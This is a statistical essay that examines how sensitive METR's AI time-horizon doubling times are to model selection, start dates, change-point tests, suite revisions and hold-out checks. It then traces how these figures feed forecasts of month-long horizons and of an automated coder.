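Removing a record model and then applying the record rule again is a more faithful test than keeping the rest of the list unchanged, which isn't quite consistent with the rule. If o3 had never come out, Claude Opus 4 would have set the record in May 2025, because its horizon of 86 minutes is longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56. Reapplying the rule to the six-model example without o3 therefore adds Claude Opus 4 and gives a doubling time of 126 days, compared with 121 days if nothing replaces o3.

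A replacement can make the effect of a deletion larger, as it does here, or smaller. The right test depends on the reason for doubting the model. If o3's horizon might be wrong, it makes sense to apply the rule again, because Opus 4 might then have set a record. If the question is only how much the slope depends on one point, simple deletion is enough.

#### Models from the same developer

Leave-one-out tests and the simple bootstrap over models both treat each model as independent evidence. But three of the six models in the example are versions of Claude Sonnet, and the other three are from OpenAI. Successive models from one company are likely to share training methods and data. If those methods suit METR's tasks, the time horizons of all that company's models will be too high, and after one model is removed, the others will still raise the fitted line. The effective number of independent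 models is then smaller than the number of models plotted, and an interval that ignores this will be too narrow.

The obvious remedy is to remove one developer at a time.

| Models in the fit | Six-model example (days) | Record models since 2023, TH1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 165 |
| Without Anthropic's | 100 | 174 |
| Without OpenAI's | 154 | 135 |

Removing Anthropic's models makes growth look faster in the small example but slower in the series since 2023, and removing OpenAI's models does the reverse. It therefore seems unlikely that either company's models are simply biased towards fast growth. The dates explain much of the difference. OpenAI made every record model from March 2023 to May 2024, so removing its models from the series since 2023 also moves the start of the fit to June 2024. This removes the first GPT-4 too, and removing that model alone lowers the doubling time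 to 143 days.

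## Choosing the start year and testing for a speedup in 2024

Leaving out the oldest models is the same as starting the fit later. Most claims that AI progress sped up in 2024 are based on a comparison between METR's long-run doubling time and the doubling time from a fit that starts in 2024. The table shows in brackets the intervals that METR published for some of its doubling times.

| Models from | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) |
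|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162–223) | 196 (stitched, no interval) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 (no interval) | 89 (no interval) |

The two doubling times people quote as evidence of a speedup are the shortest, and neither has an interval. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days on TH1, but not on TH1.1.

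The start date greatly affects forecasts. Using the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one month of work around mid-2029. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend, they gave a 50% chance that it would arrive in late 2026 or 2027.

### How the start date moves the slope

A line through the 17 models that set a record on TH1 gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's. The next table drops the oldest model from that list, then the next oldest, and so on.

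| First model in the fit | Release date | Models left | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 17 | 196 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 16 | 184 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 15 | 164 |
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 14 | 165 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 13 | 143 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 | 131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 | 139 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 10 | 135 |

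(METR's own figure since 2024 is 109 days rather than 131.)

The doubling time is shortest when the fit starts with GPT-4o, because growth was slow just before it. In the 14 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best horizon rose only from 5.4 to 9.2 minutes, or one doubling in about 560 days. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out both this slow period and the faster growth before it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, horizons doubled about every 115 days, roughly as fast as between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

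In the six-model example, a single extra model is enough to show the effect. OpenAI released the November version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 8.56 minutes, 189 days before GPT-4o. When one model joins a fit of n models, the two sums behind the slope become

N′ = N + n/(n + 1) · (d − d̄)(y − ȳ)

D′ = D + n/(n + 1) · (d − d̄)²

where d and y are the new model's date and log₂ horizon, and d̄ and ȳ are the old averages. The new model lies 360.8 days before the average date and 1.885 below the average log₂ horizon, so

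N′ = 781.3 + 6/7 × 680.2 ≈ 1,364

D′ = 89,577 + 6/7 × 130,201 ≈ 201,177

b = 1,364 / 201,177 = 0.00678 doublings per day

doubling time ≈ 147 days

Extended back to November 2023, the old line gives a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, but this version of GPT-4 had a time horizon 2.4 times as long. Starting the fit six months earlier therefore lengthens the doubling time from 115 to 147 days. Neither start date is wrong, but anyone who reports the 115-day figure should also say how it changes with a slightly earlier start.

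### The speedup in METR's paper, before and after o3

In early exploratory work for METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to nine models from 2023 and 2024, later adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got a doubling time of about six months. Using only the 2024 models, they got about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

The first version of the paper treated the speedup as a possibility. It estimated a doubling time of 212 days over the long run and 191 days for models since 2023. Kwa and colleagues described the two growth rates as consistent to within 11%. They noticed that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend but found the gap hard to distinguish from noise.

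The current version includes o3 and now gives a doubling time of 207 days over the long run and 172 days since 2023. Kwa and colleagues therefore put recent growth about 20% above the long-run rate, but they say the difference is still within the margin of error.

The paper doesn't report how much of the change comes from o3, but refitting the published horizons with and without it makes this clear. The refit since 2023 uses the nine exploratory models, which must be those from GPT-4 to o1 in the paper's list, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

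| | Long-run doubling time (days) | Since 2023 (days) | Recent growth faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper | 212 | 191 | 11% |
| Refit without o3 | 213 | 197 | 8% |
| Refit with o3 at 110 minutes | 207 | 172 | 21% |
| Current version of the paper | 207 | 172 | 20% |

Adding o3 alone accounts for the whole change. The refit without o3 doesn't quite match the first version, probably because the paper's fit since 2023 leaves out the very short tasks, while the horizons used here include them. If o3's horizon were 94 minutes, as METR later estimated, the doubling time since 2023 would be 176 days.

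The figures for 2024 alone are less stable. The first version gives a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024, and the seven exploratory models from that year give 102 days in the refit. The current version gives 143 days, although its newest model, o3, should have made growth look faster. Kwa and colleagues don't list the models behind this figure. The record models from 2024 and 2025 give about 109 days on their own, so the fit must include others. Adding the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 142 days. The paper may have included it, since it compares the 143 days with a trend on SWE-bench Verified that starts in late 2023 and includes this model. If so, starting the fit in November 2023 instead of May 2024 accounts for most of the difference between the two versions' figures for 2024.

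Kwa and colleagues can't tell whether the faster trend is noise because they have only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They call for a change-point analysis, a statistical test of whether and when a trend changed. Their paper includes a significance test for o3 but no change-point analysis.

### Why one high point is not a test

Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with p = 0.006, so a result at least this high would be very unlikely if o3 were on the trend. They found the same when they gave models partial credit instead of counting each attempt as a success or failure, and they suggest that growth since 2024 may have been faster.

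The paper doesn't explain how the p-value was calculated, and an ordinary calculation gives a much weaker result. A line fitted to the other 11 models predicts a horizon of about 47 minutes for April 2025, and o3's horizon was 2.3 times as long. But those 11 models are typically off the line by a factor of about 1.4, and predicting so close to the end of the data adds more uncertainty. Including both gives p ≈ 0.06, or about 0.11 with o3 at 94 minutes. A value as low as 0.006 would make sense if it came from METR's bootstrap over tasks, which ignores most of the scatter between models.

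A search through all the models could also easily turn up a point like this by chance. If 12 models each have a 6% chance of being this far from the line through the others, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them will be. o3 was the natural model to check because it was the newest and held the record, but the record rule favours models that were lucky in the test.

Even an undisputed p-value would show only that o3 was unusually good for its date. Growth may have become faster, in which case later models would pull further and further away from the old line. Or there may have been a one-off gain, after which horizons would grow at the old rate from a higher level. Kwa and colleagues mention that training models to take many actions in a row might keep raising the growth rate, or might give a single boost from easy improvements that will run out. One model isn't enough to tell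 which happened, because estimating a slope requires at least two points.

### How to test for a change of slope

A two-slope regression allows the line to bend once:

log₂(h) = a + b · d + g · max(0, d − c)

The last term is zero before the break date c, so the slope is b until then and b + g afterward. Growth after the break is therefore faster by the fraction g/b. The two segments meet at c, so the horizon doesn't jump. If g is zero, the formula reduces to the single line that METR uses.

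A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the question is whether it fits better by more than chance would allow. Let RSS₁ be the sum of squared distances from the straight line and RSS₂ the same sum for the bent one. If the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data, the test statistic for n models is

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / [RSS₂ / (n − 3)]

The 3 counts the fitted numbers a, b and g. A large F is evidence that the slope changed on that date.

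In practice nobody chose 2024 in advance. Analysts saw the chart bend there, or had a computer try every date and keep the one that fit best. Even if the true trend is a straight line, the best of many dates will produce a fairly large F statistic, because a break at some date will fit the noise by chance. Comparing that F statistic with the usual tables, which assume the date was chosen in advance, makes the evidence for a speedup look stronger than it is.

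The most direct correction is to simulate the search. The analyst generates thousands of artificial datasets around a straight line, with the same dates and scatter as the real data, and searches each for its best break. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the best break improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data.

A quicker method is to charge for every number that the analyst fits. The two most common scores are

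AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

where k is the number of fitted quantities and lower is better. A straight line has k = 2. The two-slope model with a searched break has k = 4, because the break date counts too. With 17 models, the bent line has to improve the first term by more than 4 to win on AIC and by more than 5.7 to win on BIC. This charge is probably too small. If there is no real break, the date is free to follow the noise in a way that an ordinary slope is not.

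### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI ran this kind of regression on its Epoch Capabilities Index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had the highest score when they were released. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the date range, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The index rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speedup that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

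The two-slope model had a lower, and therefore better, AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI counted the break date as a fitted parameter. If searching for that date should count as one more parameter, the model's advantage shrinks from 5.2 to 3.2 on AIC and from 3.4 to about 0.6 on BIC, which is close to a tie.

Epoch AI also resampled its models. The two-slope fit had a better AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and a better BIC in about 80%. The size and timing of the speedup are both quite uncertain, since the 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1 and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The 90% AIC result is not the probability that the break is real, because every resampled dataset is drawn from the same original data, which already bend.

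For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI reports a smaller speedup of 40%, in October 2024. It gives no uncertainty interval and no comparison with a straight-line fit, but it lists the horizons and dates. Going by those dates, 15 models set a record. Applying the same method to these models puts the break in early October 2024 and the speedup at 43%, so Epoch AI very likely got its result this way. In this fit, the doubling time falls from about 200 to about 140 days.

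The same calculation gives the missing 95% interval for the speedup, which is roughly 13% to 75% if the break date is treated as known in advance. But the date is poorly determined, since any break between about March 2024 and April 2025 fits nearly as well as the best one. The implied speedup ranges from about 30% for an early break to about 60% for a late one.

The result also depends on the source of the models' dates. GPT-4o and the stand-in for GPT-3.5 count as frontier by METR's dates, but came out too late to set a record by Epoch AI's.

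| | Epoch AI's dates | METR's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Record models | 15 | 17 |
| Best break | early October 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| Doubling time before the break (days) | 200 | 225 |
| Doubling time after the break (days) | 140 | 134 |
| Speedup | 43% | 68% |
| p-value if the break were known in advance | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| p-value after allowing for the search | about 0.03 | about 0.001 |

The last row uses a standard approximation for the largest statistic from many overlapping tests, instead of a full simulation. Allowing for the search makes the p-values about four times as large. A single straight line still fits noticeably worse than a bent one on either set of dates, and this is stronger evidence of a speedup than anything in METR's paper.

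Much of the difference between the columns comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both have horizons less than half as long as the single line predicts for their dates, so including them lowers the middle of the series, which a bent line can fit more closely. The GPT-3.5 horizon is weak evidence for a speedup because it is that of a stand-in model.

These p-values are also valid only if the errors are independent and the selection of models didn't change over time. If luck inflated the later records more than the earlier ones, or if developers began releasing models sooner after training, the line would bend upwards without any change in the underlying pace. The agreement between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons doesn't rule this out, because they cover many of the same models and a change in release lags would bend both trends.

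### A break in 2024 or a smooth curve

The two-slope model has to put a bend somewhere, even if growth sped up gradually over the whole period, so rejecting a straight line doesn't establish that something happened in 2024. Epoch AI left comparing its index with a smoothly accelerating curve for later work.

The comparison below uses the 17 record models with METR's dates. The smooth curve adds a d² term to the straight line. The jump model allows one sudden increase in the horizon, with the same slope before and after.

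| Shape of the trend | Fitted quantities | Sum of squares | AIC above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 5.32 | 12.1 |
| Straight line with a jump in February 2025 | 4 | 2.76 | 4.9 |
| Smooth acceleration | 3 | 2.34 | 0.1 |
| Two slopes, break in May 2024 | 4 | 2.06 | 0 |

Smooth acceleration does as well as the break on AIC and slightly better on BIC, which penalizes the break's extra parameter more heavily. On the smooth curve, the doubling time falls from about 370 days in 2019 to 160 in May 2024 and 140 in late 2025, with no abrupt change in 2024. A break in March 2022, the dataset's date for GPT-3.5, also remains plausible. It has a sum of squares of 2.61 and implies doubling times of about 290 days before the break and 165 days after.

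The jump fits less well but removes about half of the straight line's error. It assumes that horizons doubled once when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and otherwise kept growing at the old rate, with a doubling time of about 215 days. A one-off boost from new training methods would produce this pattern. Forecasts based on it would start from a higher level but keep the old growth rate.

The Bayesian reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which models the individual task results and the growth curve together, likewise found that its four curves fit about equally well. An analyst who prefers one of them needs evidence other than the fit, such as how AI companies train their models. The evidence therefore doesn't support a confident statement about the shape of the curve, including "exponential growth with a break in 2024", though the reanalysis doesn't show that the growth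 rate stayed constant either.

Fast growth up to 2025 doesn't refute Ge and colleagues' hypothesis that progress will soon level off. Kwa and colleagues point out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks very much like an exponential, and that where the curve will plateau is practically impossible to predict until growth starts to slow.

The upward bend makes a single S-shaped (logistic) curve in the horizon less plausible, because on a logarithmic axis such a curve starts out straight and then only gets flatter. A recent speedup followed by a plateau would require at least two overlapping waves of progress, for example one from larger models and a later one from training models to reason. That explanation is reasonable, but it has more adjustable parameters, and 17 points are too few to determine how large the second wave is or when it will end.

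### Whether the scale exaggerates growth in 2024

All these tests assume that a doubling of the time horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The nearly flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt this. They estimate that, at every task length, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon.

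The record models crossed most of this range in 2024. The horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May to 29 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a doubling time of about 98 days. Some of that speed may come from the scale. A fit that starts with GPT-4o is most exposed to this problem because it begins inside the flat range.

But the flat range can't explain the whole speedup. The first GPT-4 was already in that range in March 2023, and the best horizon grew by only 70% over the next 14 months, even though growth there should have been easy. If anything, ability improved even more slowly in those months than the horizons suggest. The models left the range around October 2024, so the scale alone would have slowed growth from then on, but Epoch AI's regression shows growth speeding up.

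Another check is to leave out the models inside the range. The eight record models from o1 onwards all have horizons above 30 minutes, and their doubling time on TH1 is about 143 days. The three models below the range, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have a doubling time of about 290 days. Growth is therefore about twice as fast above the range as below it. This suggests a real speedup at some time between 2022 and 2025, but the evidence is weak because the early figure comes from three models, two of them stand-ins, and from very short tasks that differ in kind from the longer ones.

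Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. After rescaling, these abilities closely match METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own improved method do. METR's straight-line assumption seems to average over the flat range, so its published horizons may track ability better than they track task length. A chart of ability would then show nearly the same trend, including any bend.

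Nguyen and Fithian's paper limits how a horizon of a few minutes can be interpreted, but it gives little support for dismissing the growth itself. They call the exponential growth in METR's chart entirely empirical and say they do not challenge it.

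## Checking the fit against later models and extending it

A line's fit to old data is weak evidence of how well it will predict new models. A hold-out test checks the predictions directly. The analyst picks a past day, fits the line using only the models, dates and fitting window known on that day, and compares its predictions with the time horizons of models released later. Those later models must not influence any part of the fit, including the choice of start date.

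### Two lines from April 2025

By 30 April 2025, two weeks after o3 came out, METR had described a slow trend since 2019 and a possible faster one since 2024. The 12 record models from GPT-2 to o3 give a slow line with a doubling time of 208 days. The six-model example, which also ends with o3, gives a fast line with a doubling time of 115 days. With d counted in days from 13 May 2024 and h in minutes, the two lines are

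slow: log₂(h) = 4.096 + 0.00481 · d

fast: log₂(h) = 3.484 + 0.00872 · d

GPT-5 came out on day 451, so the slow line predicts a horizon of 77 minutes and the fast line predicts 171. The next table gives the predictions for three later models, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets. The intervals account for scatter and uncertainty in the slope, but assume the models' errors are independent.

| Model | Measured horizon (min) | Slow line (min) | Fast line (min) |
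|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 77 (30–197) | 171 (84–349) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 (43–287) | 330 (142–768) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 (TH1.1) | 141 (54–369) | 514 (201–1,316) |

The fast line predicts all three later models better than the slow line does. It is about 20% too high for GPT-5, slightly too high for Opus 4.5 and too low for Opus 4.6. The slow line is too low for all three, by factors of 1.8, 2.6 and 5.1 respectively, but its intervals are wide and only Opus 4.6 is clearly outside them.

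Opus 4.6 has no TH1 value, so its row compares a TH1 prediction with a TH1.1 measurement. If TH1.1 lengthened its horizon as much as GPT-5's, its TH1 value would be about 7.7 hours, which is still more than three times the slow line's prediction and close to the fast line's.

The growing gap is also evidence against a one-off jump, which would have left later models about the same distance above the slow line. GPT-5 alone would fit a jump, since its time horizon and o3's were both 1.8 times the slow line's value. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were further above the line, which suggests that growth itself was faster.

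That conclusion rests on two models from one company, released ten weeks apart. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days before Opus 4.5 and also set a record, with a TH1 horizon of 173 minutes. The slow line predicts 109 minutes for that date and the fast line predicts 321, so on a logarithmic scale the model is closer to the slow line. The same test run on 20 November 2025 would have given little reason to prefer the fast trend.

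Forecasters read the evidence differently at the time. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described the year's progress as on trend or somewhat above it, and discussed an extrapolation with a doubling time of 170 days. Extrapolating at that pace from GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes gives about 3.6 hours for Opus 4.5, compared with a measured 4.8 hours. Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months during 2025.

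#### Why the prediction starts from the line

Applying the doubling time from the newest model's measured horizon, instead of from the fitted line, tests the trend only over the period since that model's release. Starting from o3's 94 minutes, the slow trend predicts 137 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly the measured 138. However, o3 was already 78% above the slow line, and starting from o3 builds that gap into the prediction. The match therefore tests the slow trend only over the 113 days between the two models.

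Starting from the last point also carries its measurement error into every later prediction. Record measurements tend to be somewhat inflated by luck, so the predictions are more likely to be too high than too low. A forecaster who believes that o3 marked a lasting jump has a reason to start there, but should state that assumption, because a lasting jump is a different model of growth from the straight line.

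#### Which later models count

The choice of later models can still bias the test. METR stated the record rule explicitly in its July 2025 comparison of domains, where it included only models with a longer horizon than any earlier model, so new models that fell short were left out. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR measures new models mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier.

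Near-frontier models provide a partial check. Claude Opus 4 had a TH1 horizon of 86 minutes, where the slow line predicts 59 and the fast line 107. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR added on 30 September 2025, had a horizon of 122 minutes, where the slow line predicts 92 and the fast line 237. Both models are above the slow line even though neither set a record, so the record rule alone doesn't explain why the slow line fails. Both are below the fast line, as expected for models short of the frontier.

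*How to game the METR plot* also makes the stronger claim that a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the straight line, because of the logistic curve METR fits. The hold-out test doesn't support this, since the two lines differed by a factor of three by November 2025 and one of them was wrong.

### The backtest in *The Customer Is the Builder*

*The Customer Is the Builder* includes a test of this kind, based on TH1.1. Its cut-off is February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. The paper fits a line to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and compares it with eight frontier models released afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6.

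The paper also resamples its models 10,000 times, but it describes this step for its future projections and gives no interval for the backtest. It concludes that the earlier trend understated later progress, but warns that this doesn't show progress will keep accelerating. It names model selection and changes in the task mix as other possible influences.

The result depends heavily on where the fit starts. The next table repeats the test with TH1 values, fitting the trend to record models released before 2025 and comparing it with the seven record models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

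| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Later models above the line | Median ratio, measured to predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 (seven models) | 231 | 7 of 7 | 2.1 |
| 2024 only (five models) | 113 | 1 of 7 | 0.8 |

Progress in 2025 was much faster than predicted by the fit that includes two versions of GPT-4, but slightly slower than predicted by the fit that leaves them out. The fit without them starts at GPT-4o, so it excludes the 14 months of slow progress before that model.

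Both tests use the February 2025 cut-off, but neither is fully blind, because an analyst today knows which start date gives good predictions. In early 2025, a fit to five models spread over seven months would have been hard to defend. Its good predictions since then are evidence that growth stayed fast, but they don't show that five models are usually enough.

### New releases and revised measurements

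The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because METR re-measured existing models for TH1.1, rather than because new models came out. The new values were lower for the two GPT-4 versions and higher for recent models.

The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart. Between them, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on TH1, or 5.74 doublings, and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on TH1.1, or 6.51 doublings. About four fifths of the extra growth comes from the lower TH1.1 value for GPT-4, a model that was almost three years old.

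METR attributes this to a change in the mix of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 without rigid selection criteria, so the suite probably now measures a slightly different quantity. METR still considers the new suite an improvement.

The other possible cause is the switch of test software from Vivaria to Inspect, which METR considers a relatively small part of the change. On the new tasks, the two systems gave similar horizons for the three models METR ran on both, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. They agreed less well on the old tasks, where o3 went from 94 to 78 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164, an increase of about a third. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and attributes some of the changes to random noise between runs.

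Comparing values from different suites can reverse the result of a hold-out test. The fast line from April 2025 predicts 171 minutes for GPT-5. On TH1, the suite used to fit that line, GPT-5's value was 19% below the prediction. On TH1.1, its value was 214 minutes, 25% above the prediction. An analyst who took the newest number from METR's page would therefore report faster progress than expected, although measurement on the original suite showed slightly slower progress.

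#### The correction of March 2026

The same problem exists within TH1.1, because METR's correction of 3 March 2026 cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

Values from before and after that date therefore shouldn't be combined in one fit. A 20% cut equals 0.32 doublings, or 29 days of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. If an analyst fits a line to the January values and then adds a model measured in April, that model can look a month behind the trend when it is actually on it.

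The January doubling times also need refitting with the corrected values. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, very close to METR's January figure, using data downloaded in October 2026, well after the correction. But its fit also includes models from 2026, and strong new models may have offset the lower values, so the similarity doesn't show that the correction had little effect.

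### One uncertain model at the end of a short fit

Opus 4.6 is the most influential evidence for continued fast growth, but its horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR leaves out the public tasks. Using the lower horizon lengthens the doubling time from 109 to 131 days in the five-model fit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. In a longer fit that adds Opus 4.6 to the 17 record models since 2019, the same change lengthens the doubling time by only about two days.

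Further corrections could make the growth in the short fit even slower. METR tried to estimate how horizons would change without noise in the task lengths. It added more noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. On private tasks alone, this method puts Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 20 minutes, which would make the five-model doubling time 149 days. METR stresses that such adjustments are very uncertain, and found that they made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

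The hold-out test is less sensitive to the disputed value for Opus 4.6. At 7 hours 11 minutes, the model is 16% below the fast line from April 2025 and three times the slow line's prediction. The value can therefore be good enough to choose between these two very different trends, but too uncertain to show whether horizons double every 109 or 131 days.

### Has the speedup lasted?

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that TH1.1 confirmed the speedup. METR had earlier suggested that growth had been faster since 2024, but based this on only about six models. According to the post, the new estimates show horizons doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The post also argues that the similar speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks explains the result.

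The post gets its 3.5-month doubling time by averaging four months for 2024–2025 and three months for 2025 alone. METR gives those figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the post seems to start both windows a year too late. METR's own figures correspond to growth of about sevenfold a year since 2023 and 17-fold since 2024, and tenfold growth falls between the two without matching either window.

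The update also provides less confirmation than the post suggests. METR's doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days, or about 3.6 months, on the old suite. The new evidence came from models released after April 2025, which METR had measured on TH1 before it changed the suite. Those models do support a speedup, as the hold-out test shows, but the further drop to 89 days came from revising the measurements.

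The post doesn't expect the fast pace to last. It attributes much of the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies could increase this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it takes up a large share, they can increase it only as fast as their total computing power grows. The post therefore expects growth to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even so, two years at the fast pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as without the speedup:

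24/3.5 − 24/7 ≈ 3.4 extra doublings, and 2^3.4 ≈ 10.6

METR's measurements so far are too uncertain to show whether the slowdown has begun. Opus 4.6 came out shortly after METR published TH1.1, and its 12-hour horizon was above the fast trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the longest horizon in METR's data is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026, presumably Claude Mythos Preview. Growth from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 17.4 hours implies a doubling time of 80 to 90 days. But METR's interval for Mythos Preview extends down to 8.5 hours, which would mean a doubling time of 200 days or more, consistent with a return to the old pace.

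Some commenters on the post saw signs of a slowdown in the horizons at 80% success. On METR's chart, these had grown quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. The numbers supported that reading at first. From o3's 20 minutes to about 70 for Opus 4.6, the doubling time was roughly 163 days. The April 2026 model, however, has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which brings the doubling time since o3 down to about 115 days. (The comparison is rough because the value for o3 comes from TH1 and predates the March correction.)

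METR's TH1.1 series stops there, and *The Customer Is the Builder* describes it as no longer actively updated, so a slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 wouldn't appear in it. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers indirect evidence, since it has no fixed relationship to task length. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the index's current growth at 15 points a year. That doesn't look like a slowdown, because it is about the rate Epoch AI had found for the period after April 2024.

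### When horizons would reach a month of work

Differences in the doubling time matter most when people extend the trend. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours on 5 February 2026, the number of doublings needed to reach a month of human work (167 hours) is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days per doubling, this takes 338 days. At 131 days it takes 498, and at 196 days it takes 745.

This calculation treats the horizon of Opus 4.6 as exact because it starts from that last point. The next table also shows the dates when the calculation starts from the model's private-task horizon instead. The last column gives the projections in *The Customer Is the Builder*, which start from fitted lines and have a doubling time of 129 days for the recent trend.

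| Doubling time (days) | From 12 hours | From 7 hours 11 minutes | From a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 (since 2024) | January 2027 | March 2027 | – |
| 131 (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 196 (since 2019) | February 2028 | July 2028 | November 2028 |

The choice of window moves the date by 13 months in the first column. Starting from the fitted line instead of Opus 4.6 moves it by another three months for the recent trend and nine months for the long-run trend, because Opus 4.6 is above both lines. For the recent trend, resampling the models gives a 5th to 95th percentile range of April 2027 to February 2028.

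Forecasts from April 2025 were even further apart. The fast line in the hold-out test reaches 167 hours in June 2027, and the slow line reaches it in August 2029. Models released since April 2025 make a date in 2029 look late, but they haven't narrowed the remaining range to a few months.

Requiring 80% success delays the projected date of a month-long horizon by more than switching between the two recent windows changes it. *The Customer Is the Builder* puts that date between September 2028 and August 2030 at the 80% success rate. METR couldn't verify a 167-hour horizon with TH1.1, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

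### How the AI Futures Project used the faster rates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built such trends into a larger model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate and 4.5 in Eli Lifland's.

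They gave three reasons: the faster trend in TH1.1, new models that continued the fast trend since 2024, and further analysis of the existing data. The first reason partly reflects a revised measurement, while the second is new evidence. They didn't say how much each reason contributed to the update, so readers can't tell how far the forecast would move back if METR revised its suite again.

Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

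Going from 70 minutes, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes about 10.7 doublings. That is 59 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months and 43 months if each takes four, a difference of 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Even with both changes, steady growth from February 2026 would reach a work-year only in late 2029. Kokotajlo's date is earlier because the project's model allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

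By August, the project was relying less on time horizons. According to its second update, nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will bend upwards, which leads to very different dates. The project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the project prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

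Growth estimates from the new measures still depend on the newest model. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speedup in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Subtracting one, so that no speedup counts as zero, gives a rise from 0.25 to 3 and a doubling time of about two months. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, Kokotajlo used the date on which the trend would have reached that model's level, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. This is the same precaution as starting a forecast from the fitted line.

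In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update. According to its title, an intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the update as a reaction to a METR report on work inside Anthropic. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility, and points out that small changes in an exponential growth rate can change such dates substantially.

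### What a published doubling time should state

Much of the disagreement over these figures comes from missing details that would take a few lines to publish. Someone who wants to repeat a fit needs to know:

- **Models:** the full list, the rule that selected them, and any model the analyst left out because its horizon was missing or unreliable.
- **Dates:** the date used for each model, and whether it marks the announcement, the release or the end of training.
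- **Window:** the first and last dates, and whether the analyst chose them before looking at the trend.
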